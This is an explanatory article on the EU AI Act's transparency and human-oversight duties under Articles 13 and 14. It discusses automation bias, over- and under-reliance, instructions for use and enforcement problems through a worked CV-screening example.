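# Transparency and anti-automation-bias requirements in AI regulation

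## What the rules require and what they assume about users

Transparency and human oversight requirements are legal duties to inform people about an AI system, or to have a person oversee it, when its output is used in a decision. They appear in the European Union's AI Act, in medical device regulation and in laws on automated decisions by public bodies. Some also address automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough. Most are based on the expectation that people who know enough about a system will accept its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

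Recruitment software is a typical case. One of the European Commission's worked examples for the AI Act is a tool that compares CVs, skills and past placements with a job description. It produces scores, labels such as "high fit" or "low fit", and rankings such as the top five candidates. Recruiters use this output to draw up their shortlist and may override it. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk, the category with the Act's heaviest duties, because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. Suppose the tool labels an applicant "low fit" because her CV has a three-year gap, which she spent caring for a parent. The recruiter has two hundred applications to review and sees this label before her CV.

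The Act has different rules for informing the employer, the recruiter and the applicant. The employer is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the tool in its work. Article 13, in the consolidated text on the Commission's website, requires the tool's provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) to give the employer instructions for use. These state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people.

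The recruiter is the overseer, the person who monitors the system and can override it. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the tool in a form that lets the recruiter understand its limits, interpret its scores, stay aware of automation bias and disregard an output. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

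The applicant, as the affected person, gets less information, some of it only after the decision. The employer must tell her that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about her. If the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

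The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed their start for recruitment and the Act's other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 86, although the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk have also moved to the later date.

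### From disclosure to a better decision

For the recruiter to correct the tool's mistake about the applicant, several things have to happen in order. The provider must disclose that the tool does badly on interrupted careers. The recruiter must read this, understand it, and recognise that the label on his screen is one of these mistakes. He must have the time and authority to move the applicant up the list, and he must use them. His own judgement of her must then be better than the tool's. A rule can fail at any of these steps, and doing well at one does not make up for failing at another. If disclosure, reading, understanding, recognition and action each succeeded four times in five, independently, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in three.

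*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes cases of such breaks. Disclosure failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had little information and inadequate training about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. They struggled to override it in the emergencies that led to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Understanding failed in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers received risk scores for violence between partners, often without enough training to interpret them, and sometimes followed the scores uncritically.

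The AI Act does little to ensure that people read what providers disclose. Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", but a complete account of accuracy across groups and conditions is seldom concise. The article also addresses the employer as an organisation, so whether the instructions reach the recruiter depends on the training the employer arranges.

Recognising an error is harder than learning that errors occur. A recruiter who knows that a tool is right nine times in ten knows that one label in ten is wrong, but has no idea which one. Finding it means opening the CVs, and that takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers a formal model of the choice between accepting advice and working out the answer alone. Write p(AI) and p(human) for the chances that the AI and the unaided person are right, ν for the benefit of a right decision, β for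 the cost of a wrong one and λ for the cost of the effort. A rational person accepts the advice when

p(AI) > p(human) − λ / (ν + β)

Suppose the recruiter judges 92% of applicants correctly when he reads the whole CV, the tool judges 88% correctly, and the effort of reading matters to him a tenth as much as what he has at stake in the decision. The accuracy he requires before accepting the tool's label then falls to 82%, so he accepts it although he would have judged better himself. He may do so even if he understands the instructions for use perfectly. The model is simplified, since it assumes a person who trusts the AI and calculates coolly, but it identifies a cause of error that more information would not remove. The remedy proposed with the model is a bonus for independent decisions.

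According to the EDPS, an algorithm used in Poland's job centres between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The Commission's examples for the AI Act include a similar case, in which caseworkers in an employment agency may rely heavily on a ranking system to manage large volumes of applications.

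Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the EDPS builds on, hold that effective oversight needs a technical means of intervening, access to relevant information, the power to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A transparency rule supplies only the information. The other three conditions depend on how the provider builds the system and, to a large extent, on how the deployer runs the workplace.

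### Automation bias and its origin in aviation

Psychologists who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s named the checking problem "automation bias". In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for errors that follow when people treat automated cues as a substitute for looking for information and thinking it through. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a recruiter turns down a good applicant because a tool labels the applicant "low fit". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a recruiter overlooks a forged certificate because the tool raised no alert.

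*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on how often this happens to people who know that the system is fallible. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six more. The experimenters told the students that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges were.

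The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and only one student followed none. Lack of information does not explain these errors, because all the aided students remembered that the gauges were accurate, and on average they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They had taken in the right disclosure but still did not look at the gauges when it mattered.

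The aid nevertheless improved their results. Aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.68. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The participants were undergraduates at a desktop computer who were also doing a tracking task, so the error rates do not carry over to recruiters or doctors. But the result shows that whether people make automation-related errors is a separate question from whether the system makes their decisions worse.

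Aviation researchers also noticed early on that people sometimes neglect useful automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse", in contrast to "misuse", their term for overreliance, and attributed it largely to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When the danger is rare enough, most alarms are false, and operators learn to ignore them all.

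### Reliance and trust

Overreliance can be measured as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both are low, which requires the person to tell right advice from wrong.

Researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the definitions just given. Ten others recorded each person's judgement before showing the advice and looked at cases where the two differed. The difference matters when a recruiter wrongly decides to reject an applicant and the tool then agrees. The first method counts this as over-reliance, even though the tool did not change his decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" but calculates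 both only from cases of initial disagreement, so its percentages are not comparable with those from a study that counts every case.

Reliance also differs from trust. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust inclines people to rely on a system, but workload, time and effort matter too. A recruiter may distrust a ranking and follow it anyway because he has two hundred applications to review. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. A deployer whose overseers report healthy scepticism in a survey therefore has no evidence that they catch errors. It could get some by counting the advice they accept and reject, and checking that advice against the right answers.

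### When less overreliance makes decisions worse

In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting wrong advice automatically produces the right answer, three numbers determine how often the final decision is correct. With *a* for the AI's accuracy, *u* for underreliance and *o* for overreliance,

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which people accept right advice plus the share in which they reject wrong advice. If a tool is right in 90% of cases, and recruiters reject 5% of its right advice (underreliance) and accept 60% of its wrong advice (overreliance), their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895. Suppose a prominent warning about automation bias then makes the recruiters warier of all the tool's advice, so that overreliance drops to 40% but underreliance rises to 10%. Their accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.87.

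| Per 1,000 cases | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (out of 900) | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 100) | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions | 105 | 130 |

The warning reduced overreliance, as intended, but decisions got worse. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, so each percentage point of added underreliance cancels out a nine-point reduction in overreliance. The warning would have improved decisions only if underreliance had stayed below about 7.2%. In both conditions, the recruiters also did slightly worse than the tool alone because they rejected more right advice than wrong advice.

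The numbers are invented, but experiments have found the trade-off. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI playing devil's advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Overreliance is also not always the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, teams failed to use correct AI help in 3.9% of the opportunities, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not show which error led to more wrong answers. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the share of teams that abandoned a correct one rose above 10%.

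How often people follow advice overall reveals little about how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow an AI two times in three when it is right two times in three. If they override it exactly where it is wrong, they reach 100% accuracy, but if they override it only where it is right, they reach 33%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. A general warning can address only the first, because it contains no information about the case on the screen. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all will be most accurate with a 90% accurate tool by accepting everything, which is total overreliance. To reduce overreliance without increasing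 underreliance, a measure has to help people see which advice is wrong.

Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, but lawmakers have reasons to weigh them differently. In the worked example, the warning prevented 20 wrong acceptances of the tool's advice but caused 45 wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance does more than 2.25 times the harm of a wrong rejection, the warning reduced total harm. That could easily be true where the tool's errors are mostly good applicants labeled "low fit" and the recruiter's needless overrides lead only to some extra interviews. If the tool errs mainly by recommending unsuitable people, wrong rejections could be the more harmful mistake.

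Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that measures against automation bias can lead to overcorrection, which harms deployers and affected people. They also suggest that a legislator might accept some human error in order to keep decisions with humans. That is a value judgement, which accuracy figures cannot settle. Even judging only by consequences, the people involved may weigh the same mistake differently. When an employer with two hundred applications wrongly rejects one good applicant, the employer loses little, but the applicant loses the job.

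## Instructions for use under Article 13 of the EU AI Act

A recruiter can watch for an AI tool's weaknesses only if someone tells him about them, and Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to do so. The article's first paragraph covers the system's design, the second covers the form of the instructions for use, and the third covers their content.

### Design and form

Paragraph 1 requires providers to build a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. This duty concerns the product, so a good manual is not enough to fulfil it. If a recruitment tool shows a score of 62 whose meaning changes from one vacancy to the next, the recruiter will struggle to interpret it even with a well-written manual. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the paragraph requires the type and degree of transparency that providers and deployers need to meet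 their own obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, rather than a fixed level. For example, an employer has to monitor the tool and assign people to oversee it, so the tool must provide enough information for both tasks.

Paragraph 2 requires instructions that deployers can understand, in digital or another suitable form. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble and reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains this duty. Providers should consider what their target customers need and can be expected to know, and write in a language those customers easily understand. Where appropriate, providers should add examples, for instance of the system's limitations or of uses they rule out. Under the recital, the instructions should also help deployers choose the right system. But Article 13 only requires the instructions to accompany the system, so an employer may first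 read about a weakness after signing the contract.

### The twelve required items

Paragraph 3 lists the minimum content. Half of the twelve items are conditional.

| What the instructions must contain | When |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | Always |
| The intended purpose | Always |
| Accuracy and its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Always |
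| Known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Always |
| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Where applicable |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | When appropriate |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | When appropriate |
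| Information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately | Where applicable |
| Changes that the provider had already planned when the system's compliance was first assessed | If any |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting the output | Always |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, including updates | Always |
| How deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs | Where relevant |

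Several of the conditional items are among those that would most help a recruiter assess the label on his screen: how the tool performs on people like the applicant, what data it needs, what the label means and whether the tool can give reasons for it. Article 13 does not specify who decides whether a condition is met, so the provider decides first. "Where applicable" mostly depends on a fact, such as whether the tool has a function for showing reasons. "When appropriate" is more open to argument. A provider of recruitment software would struggle to justify leaving out performance for groups, since the tool exists to sort people, but the provider still chooses which groups to report. It is harder to understand why the information on interpreting the output is conditional, because paragraph 1 requires every high-risk system to be interpretable.

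The unconditional items also leave the provider choices. It must state its accuracy metrics, but Article 13 does not prescribe which ones. It must disclose circumstances that it knows or could foresee, so a provider that never tested its tool on applicants with career breaks might say nothing about them. The lack of testing would be a weak defence, because career breaks are common. Foreseeable misuse includes rejecting every "low fit" applicant without opening a CV.

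The statement of purpose can also affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a general-purpose AI system may count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. Providers therefore have a reason to list many excluded uses, even if the list doesn't help the people who work with the system.

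AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, explains Article 13 item by item in a guideline developed from a pilot scheme with companies. The guideline is not binding, and the agency plans to update it as European standards and the amended Act develop. On some items, AESIA asks for more than the Act does. The Act requires providers to disclose how a system performs for particular groups, and AESIA reads this as requiring that the system not treat people unfairly. The Act's item on changes covers only those planned in advance, but AESIA also wants providers to tell deployers about later changes, since these can alter the system's behaviour and accuracy.

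Some of AESIA's other advice could lead to incomplete instructions. It suggests an outline for a web page, wiki or document that covers contact details, purpose, recommended and discouraged uses, accuracy, potential biases, possible attacks, data, logs and version history. The outline has no entry for human oversight measures, which the Act always requires and AESIA discusses in another chapter, so a provider who only filled in the outline would omit them. AESIA also advises "prudence", by which it means withholding information that could confuse users, help attackers or reveal confidential data. The last two are good reasons to withhold information. The risk of confusing users is a more doubtful reason, because a provider could use it to justify leaving out unfavourable error rates.

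### Whether Article 13 requires explanations of individual outputs

The provider writes the instructions before the tool processes the applicant's CV, so the instructions cannot explain why it labelled her "low fit". Only the system could supply that explanation, when it produces the label. Article 13 does not expressly require systems to do this, and interpretations differ on whether it does so implicitly.

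AESIA takes the broad view and wants providers to build in ways of explaining the system's general logic, its treatment of groups of similar cases and each individual decision. In its example of a system that grants financial aid to families, officials can look up the general criteria, check that families of similar size and income get similar decisions, and examine a single family's case. AESIA also recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have led to a different result. For example, a family refused aid might learn that it would have qualified if its application had mentioned a dependent relative. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, similarly lists explainability techniques as a way to comply with Article 13(1) and with several of the required items.

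The wording of the Article favours a narrower duty. It requires providers to describe a system's ability to help explain its output "where applicable", a condition that would make little sense if every system had to have that ability. When the legislature wanted explanations of individual decisions, it said so expressly, as in the applicant's right under Article 86. People also don't always need reasons to interpret an output. A recruiter who knows that one "low fit" label in fifteen is wrong knows roughly how far to trust the label, even without knowing why a particular applicant received it. On this reading, the provider must make individual explanations possible only where deployers could not otherwise interpret the output and use it properly.

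In the European Commission's text, Article 13(1) ties the required transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the high-risk chapter, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. On the narrower reading, an employer may therefore owe an applicant an explanation of the main elements of a decision even though Article 13 does not require the provider to supply the information needed for it. The employer would be wise to ask for that information in the contract.

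### Three entries for a CV-screening tool

A document can look compliant with the list of required items without being useful to a recruiter. Suppose a provider tests its tool on 2,000 past applications that experienced recruiters have read in full. The recruiters judged half of the applicants suitable. The tool's labels agree with their judgments in 1,760 cases, or 88%. It labels 84 suitable applicants "low fit" and 156 unsuitable ones "high fit". The table shows two ways the provider could write each of three entries based on this test.

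| Entry | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system achieves 88% accuracy on a representative data set. Results may vary with the quality and completeness of CVs. | We tested the tool on 2,000 applications, half of them from suitable applicants. It labelled 84 of the 1,000 suitable applicants "low fit" and 156 of the 1,000 unsuitable ones "high fit". |
| Performance for groups | We have tested the system for fairness across relevant groups and found no significant concerns. | The tool does badly on career breaks of a year or more. It labelled 30 of 100 suitable applicants with such a break "low fit", against 54 of 900 without one. |
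| Interpretation and oversight | Scores support professional judgement and do not replace it. Users should remain aware of automation bias. | Read the CV before rejecting a "low fit" applicant with a break of a year or more. In our test, 30 of 120 such labels were wrong, against 54 of 808 for other applicants. |

The vague entries use the vocabulary of the Act, and the first gives a figure. The recruiter learns from them that about one label in eight is wrong, but not which labels to check. From the usable entries, he learns that a "low fit" label is wrong one time in four after a long career break and one time in fifteen otherwise. If his 200 applications resemble the test set, twelve will be "low fit" CVs with a long career break, and he should find about three suitable applicants by checking them. This kind of information can reduce overreliance without making him distrust the tool in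 general.

It will not find all the mistakes. The tool would label about eight suitable applicants in his pile "low fit", and five of them would be among some eighty applicants with the same label and no long break. The figures also depend on the proportion of applicants who are suitable. If only one in five of the employer's applicants is suitable, and the tool's error rates within each group stay the same, then only one in thirteen "low fit" labels given to applicants with a career break is wrong. A usable entry therefore gives the proportion of suitable applicants in the test, as the first one does, so that the employer can adjust the figures to its own applicants.

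All of this assumes that the provider looked at career breaks. If it had compared only men with women, the weakness might have appeared as a slightly higher error rate for women, which would not have helped the recruiter much with any particular CV.

### From the risk file to the recruiter

Even a good entry can be lost, because it has to be passed on several times. The provider should first record the problem with career breaks in its risk file, since Article 9 deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It should also describe the problem in the technical documentation. Article 11, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires this documentation to show authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some systems) that the system complies. The instructions for use are for customers, and the provider decides which of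 the product's defects to describe in them and how plainly.

Article 26 then requires the employer to take measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions, which gives the provider's wording legal weight. A sentence such as "users must verify every output" is easy for the provider to write, but it may oblige the employer to have staff read every CV, the work it bought the tool to avoid. If the recruiter skips the check, the provider can point to the instructions, so a broad warning of this kind protects the provider more than it informs the recruiter.

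Outside checks on the instructions for use are limited. According to the European Union's amending regulation, notified bodies are currently relevant only for biometric systems among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A provider of recruitment software therefore assesses its own compliance, including its instructions, before selling the tool, though public authorities can investigate later. Article 13 requires the instructions to be comprehensible to deployers, but it does not require the provider to test them with deployers.

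Nobody has an express duty to check that the recruiter has read the instructions, and the employer decides what the recruiter's training contains. AESIA lists 32 documents and records that can support compliance, 13 of them for the deployer alone to produce. One of these covers how the deployer has given its staff access to the instructions, but none covers whether anyone has read or understood them.

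The 2026 amendment also weakened a more general duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The amending regulation cites the burden on companies, especially small ones, as the reason for the change. An employer could now comply with Article 4 by running a suitable course even if one of its recruiters understood none of it, but that recruiter might still lack the competence that Article 26 will require of an overseer once it applies.

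Logs could give an employer better evidence of whether the instructions work than questioning its recruiters would. Recruiters might remember the instructions without following them, just as the students in Skitka's flying experiment remembered that their gauges were reliable and still did not look at them. The instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record when a recruiter opens a CV, the employer can count how many of the twelve CVs he opened before rejecting anyone. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but Article 13 does not require the logs to record when CVs are opened.

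### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed the application of Article 13 but left its text unchanged. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were missing and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. The transparency standard, identified as prEN 18229-2 in VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), is still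 a draft, so providers writing instructions now have no harmonised standard to follow.

Article 13 may never fully apply to some products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 13. The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding rules to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

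Tools already on the market have a longer-lasting exemption. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An employer could buy such a tool in 2029 and receive no Article 13 instructions with it. The amended Article 111 does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether regular retraining would end the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

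## Human oversight and automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers what the recruiter must be able to do. Like Article 13, which covers what providers must tell the recruiter's employer, it is a design rule for providers. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is also the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, although overseers are likely to have others.

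### From design to the overseer's abilities

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It is particularly meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The person overseeing the system is therefore there to catch mistakes that better data and testing did not remove, and these may be hard to spot.

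Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a recruitment tool could hide its label for each CV until the recruiter has opened the CV. The provider could also instruct the employer to have a second recruiter re-read one in ten rejected CVs, though the employer may skip this when busy.

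Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in a form that gives them to overseers "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example with the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that the tool has begun to label nearly everyone "low fit" |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember, at the two-hundredth application, that he may be accepting labels unchecked |
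| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 means for this vacancy |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Move an applicant up the list |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt the ranking when CVs are loading with pages missing |

Of the five points in Article 14(4), only point (b) concerns the overseer's own tendency to over-rely on the system's output, rather than the system itself. It applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, such as recruitment tools.

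The Spanish agency AESIA (2025) has a separate, non-binding guideline on oversight. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each proposal before it takes effect. It is wary of letting the system act first and having a person correct it later, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. It also recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. With these records, an employer can at least count how often its recruiters disagree with the tool.

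### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing features such as face or gait with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

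The rule reduces overreliance but increases underreliance somewhat. Suppose each of two officers would accept 30% of false matches and reject 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, both accept only 9% of the false matches, but at least one rejects nearly 10% of the true ones. The benefit shrinks if the second officer knows the first has approved the match. Even officers who work separately look at the same two faces, so a close lookalike may fool both.

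The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Most of the Commission's examples of remote identification come from these fields, including searching CCTV recordings for known criminals and looking for members of terrorist groups at a major event. Legislators can therefore remove the most specific safeguard in Article 14 from the uses where a false match may lead to an arrest, although the general duties in paragraph 4 still apply.

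### What it means to "remain aware"

Under point (b), the provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat a notice as enough, such as a page in the manual or a banner above the ranking, and they reject this reading. Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its notice has made anyone aware of the bias cannot know whether oversight is effective.

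The text supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The word "remain" suggests that a single notice is not enough, since a recruiter who saw a warning during training in January may have forgotten it by June. But people can remain aware of automation bias without acting differently. The students in Skitka's flying experiment knew that their computer aid could fail and followed it anyway. A lighter workload may also reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves criticise point (b) for covering only awareness. A duty to reduce the bias therefore has to come from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. This reading is reasonable because paragraph 4 presents the five abilities as ways of implementing the paragraphs before it, but no court has confirmed it.

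The drafting history does not settle the matter. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, mentioned automation bias. The European Parliament went further in an opinion, citing experiments and calling for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to "overcome" the bias. The recital on human oversight in the final Act contains none of this.

AESIA recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs. In one example, a system for family benefits proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official must notice this and enter the right range. In another, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must correct it. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it in testing and training. AESIA recommends using it only in test environments, since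 a planted error in live use could cause a real one.

Testing a recruiter with planted errors gives much better evidence of oversight than a signed form saying that he has read a warning, but the test needs several errors. A recruiter who accepts 40% of wrong labels has a 60% chance of catching a single planted error, but only a 0.6% chance of catching ten out of ten. AESIA describes analysing only people's responses to wrong outputs, so someone who rejected every label would get a perfect score. The test should therefore include correct labels too, and count how many of those he rejects. People may also be more alert in a test than in ordinary work. AESIA's list of supporting documents includes the manual that describes the forced-error mode, but not the test results.

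### Causes that the provider does not control

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 gives the duty to address automation bias to the provider, rather than to the employer or to both. Research links automation bias to the interface and the information it presents, which the provider controls. But it also links the bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, task difficulty and the social environment. The employer controls many of these, and some depend on the recruiter. Article 14 focuses on the provider because the Act follows European product safety law, which regulates products mainly through the companies that make them.

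The recruiter needs ten hours to read two hundred applications at three minutes each. If the employer allows two hours, he can read only forty and must judge the rest by the tool's labels, even if he is fully aware of automation bias. A better interface could direct him to the forty CVs where the tool is most likely to be wrong, but he would still not have time to read the other 160.

Article 26(2) may fill part of the gap, although it does not mention automation bias. It requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that what is "necessary" depends on what Article 14 expects of overseers. They call this reading possible and, in their opinion, plausible. Under it, deployers would have to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias as far as the deployers control its causes, for instance by training recruiters. "Support"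 could reasonably include enough time. An employer accused of breaching this duty would reply that the legislature put automation bias in the provider's article and left it out of the deployer's, even though the negotiators had discussed giving users and deployers a larger share of oversight.

Article 14(3) also allows a provider to identify a workload limit as an oversight measure for the deployer, for example that no recruiter should process more than twenty applications an hour. The limit would go into the instructions for use, which the employer must take steps to follow, so it would bind the employer without stretching the meaning of Article 26(2). Few providers will want to include such a limit, because customers buy the tool to save time and a competitor's instructions may not have one.

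### Proving that automation bias occurred

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine, so an authority may have to show that overseers were not aware of automation bias. Awareness is an inner state, but that alone does not make the rule unenforceable, since criminal courts regularly infer intent from evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that the measures failed, but the bias is hard to prove too.

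A single decision is rarely enough to establish automation bias. If a recruiter rejects an applicant with a three-year career break after seeing her "low fit" label, he may have relied on the label or reached the same conclusion from her CV. Telling the two apart usually takes many decisions, and preferably an experiment in which some recruiters see the label and others do not. Laux and Ruschemeier expect re-enacting decisions in this way to be too slow and expensive for most legal proceedings. Standardised tests might reduce the cost, but none exists for this purpose, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

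They consider expert testimony the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine what the overseers were told and how long they took. If the logs show that a recruiter confirmed 150 "low fit" labels in ten minutes, he spent an average of four seconds on each and cannot have read the CVs. This is strong evidence of poor oversight, though it does not prove that any particular applicant would otherwise have got an interview.

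Experts also need to know what the right decision was. The provider's test in the Article 13 example treated the judgement of experienced recruiters as the right answer, but that was a convention, and others might choose a different one. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a case from Langer and colleagues. The provider of a tool that selects candidates for interview sets its own fairness standard, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

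If the overseer lets the list stand, he has missed an error by the provider's standard, but he may have considered the numbers and judged the selection fair. Whatever the provider's threshold, he has to respect EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The sample is also so small that inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal. An authority could hardly prove from this list that the overseer relied too much on the tool, because it would first have to show that the tool was wrong.

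Enforcement could also give providers a reason to encourage too many overrides, if an overseer's acceptance of a wrong output counts as evidence of a breach but a needless override does not. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that some providers may respond this way, for example by having the system display warnings that its output may be wrong. An employer could add to the problem by rewarding recruiters for overrides. If a tool is right nine times in ten, a recruiter who overrides 100 randomly chosen labels to meet a quota will reverse about 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones. A provider could instead design the system to minimise the expected harm from both kinds of error, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that this would exceed what point (b) requires.

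### The case for a flexible duty

The wording of point (b) is defensible, largely for reasons that Laux and Ruschemeier give. Research on automation bias in high-risk uses of AI is still developing, and the causes of the bias and its remedies are uncertain. It is also unclear how the bias interacts with algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Legal scholars disagree about whether and how law can reduce cognitive biases.

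The Act's listed uses also vary widely, and include assessing students, scoring credit and dispatching emergency services. A forced delay before each decision might help a recruiter but endanger someone waiting for an ambulance. A law that prescribed one remedy would have applied it to both, and would have been slow to change when better evidence arrived. A strict duty to prevent automation bias would make providers responsible for workloads that their customers set.

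These are good reasons not to prescribe a particular remedy, but weaker reasons to omit a duty to test, because when nobody knows in advance what will work, the provider has to find out. Article 14 could have let providers choose their measures and required them to show that typical overseers catch errors without rejecting too much good advice. It does not expressly require this.

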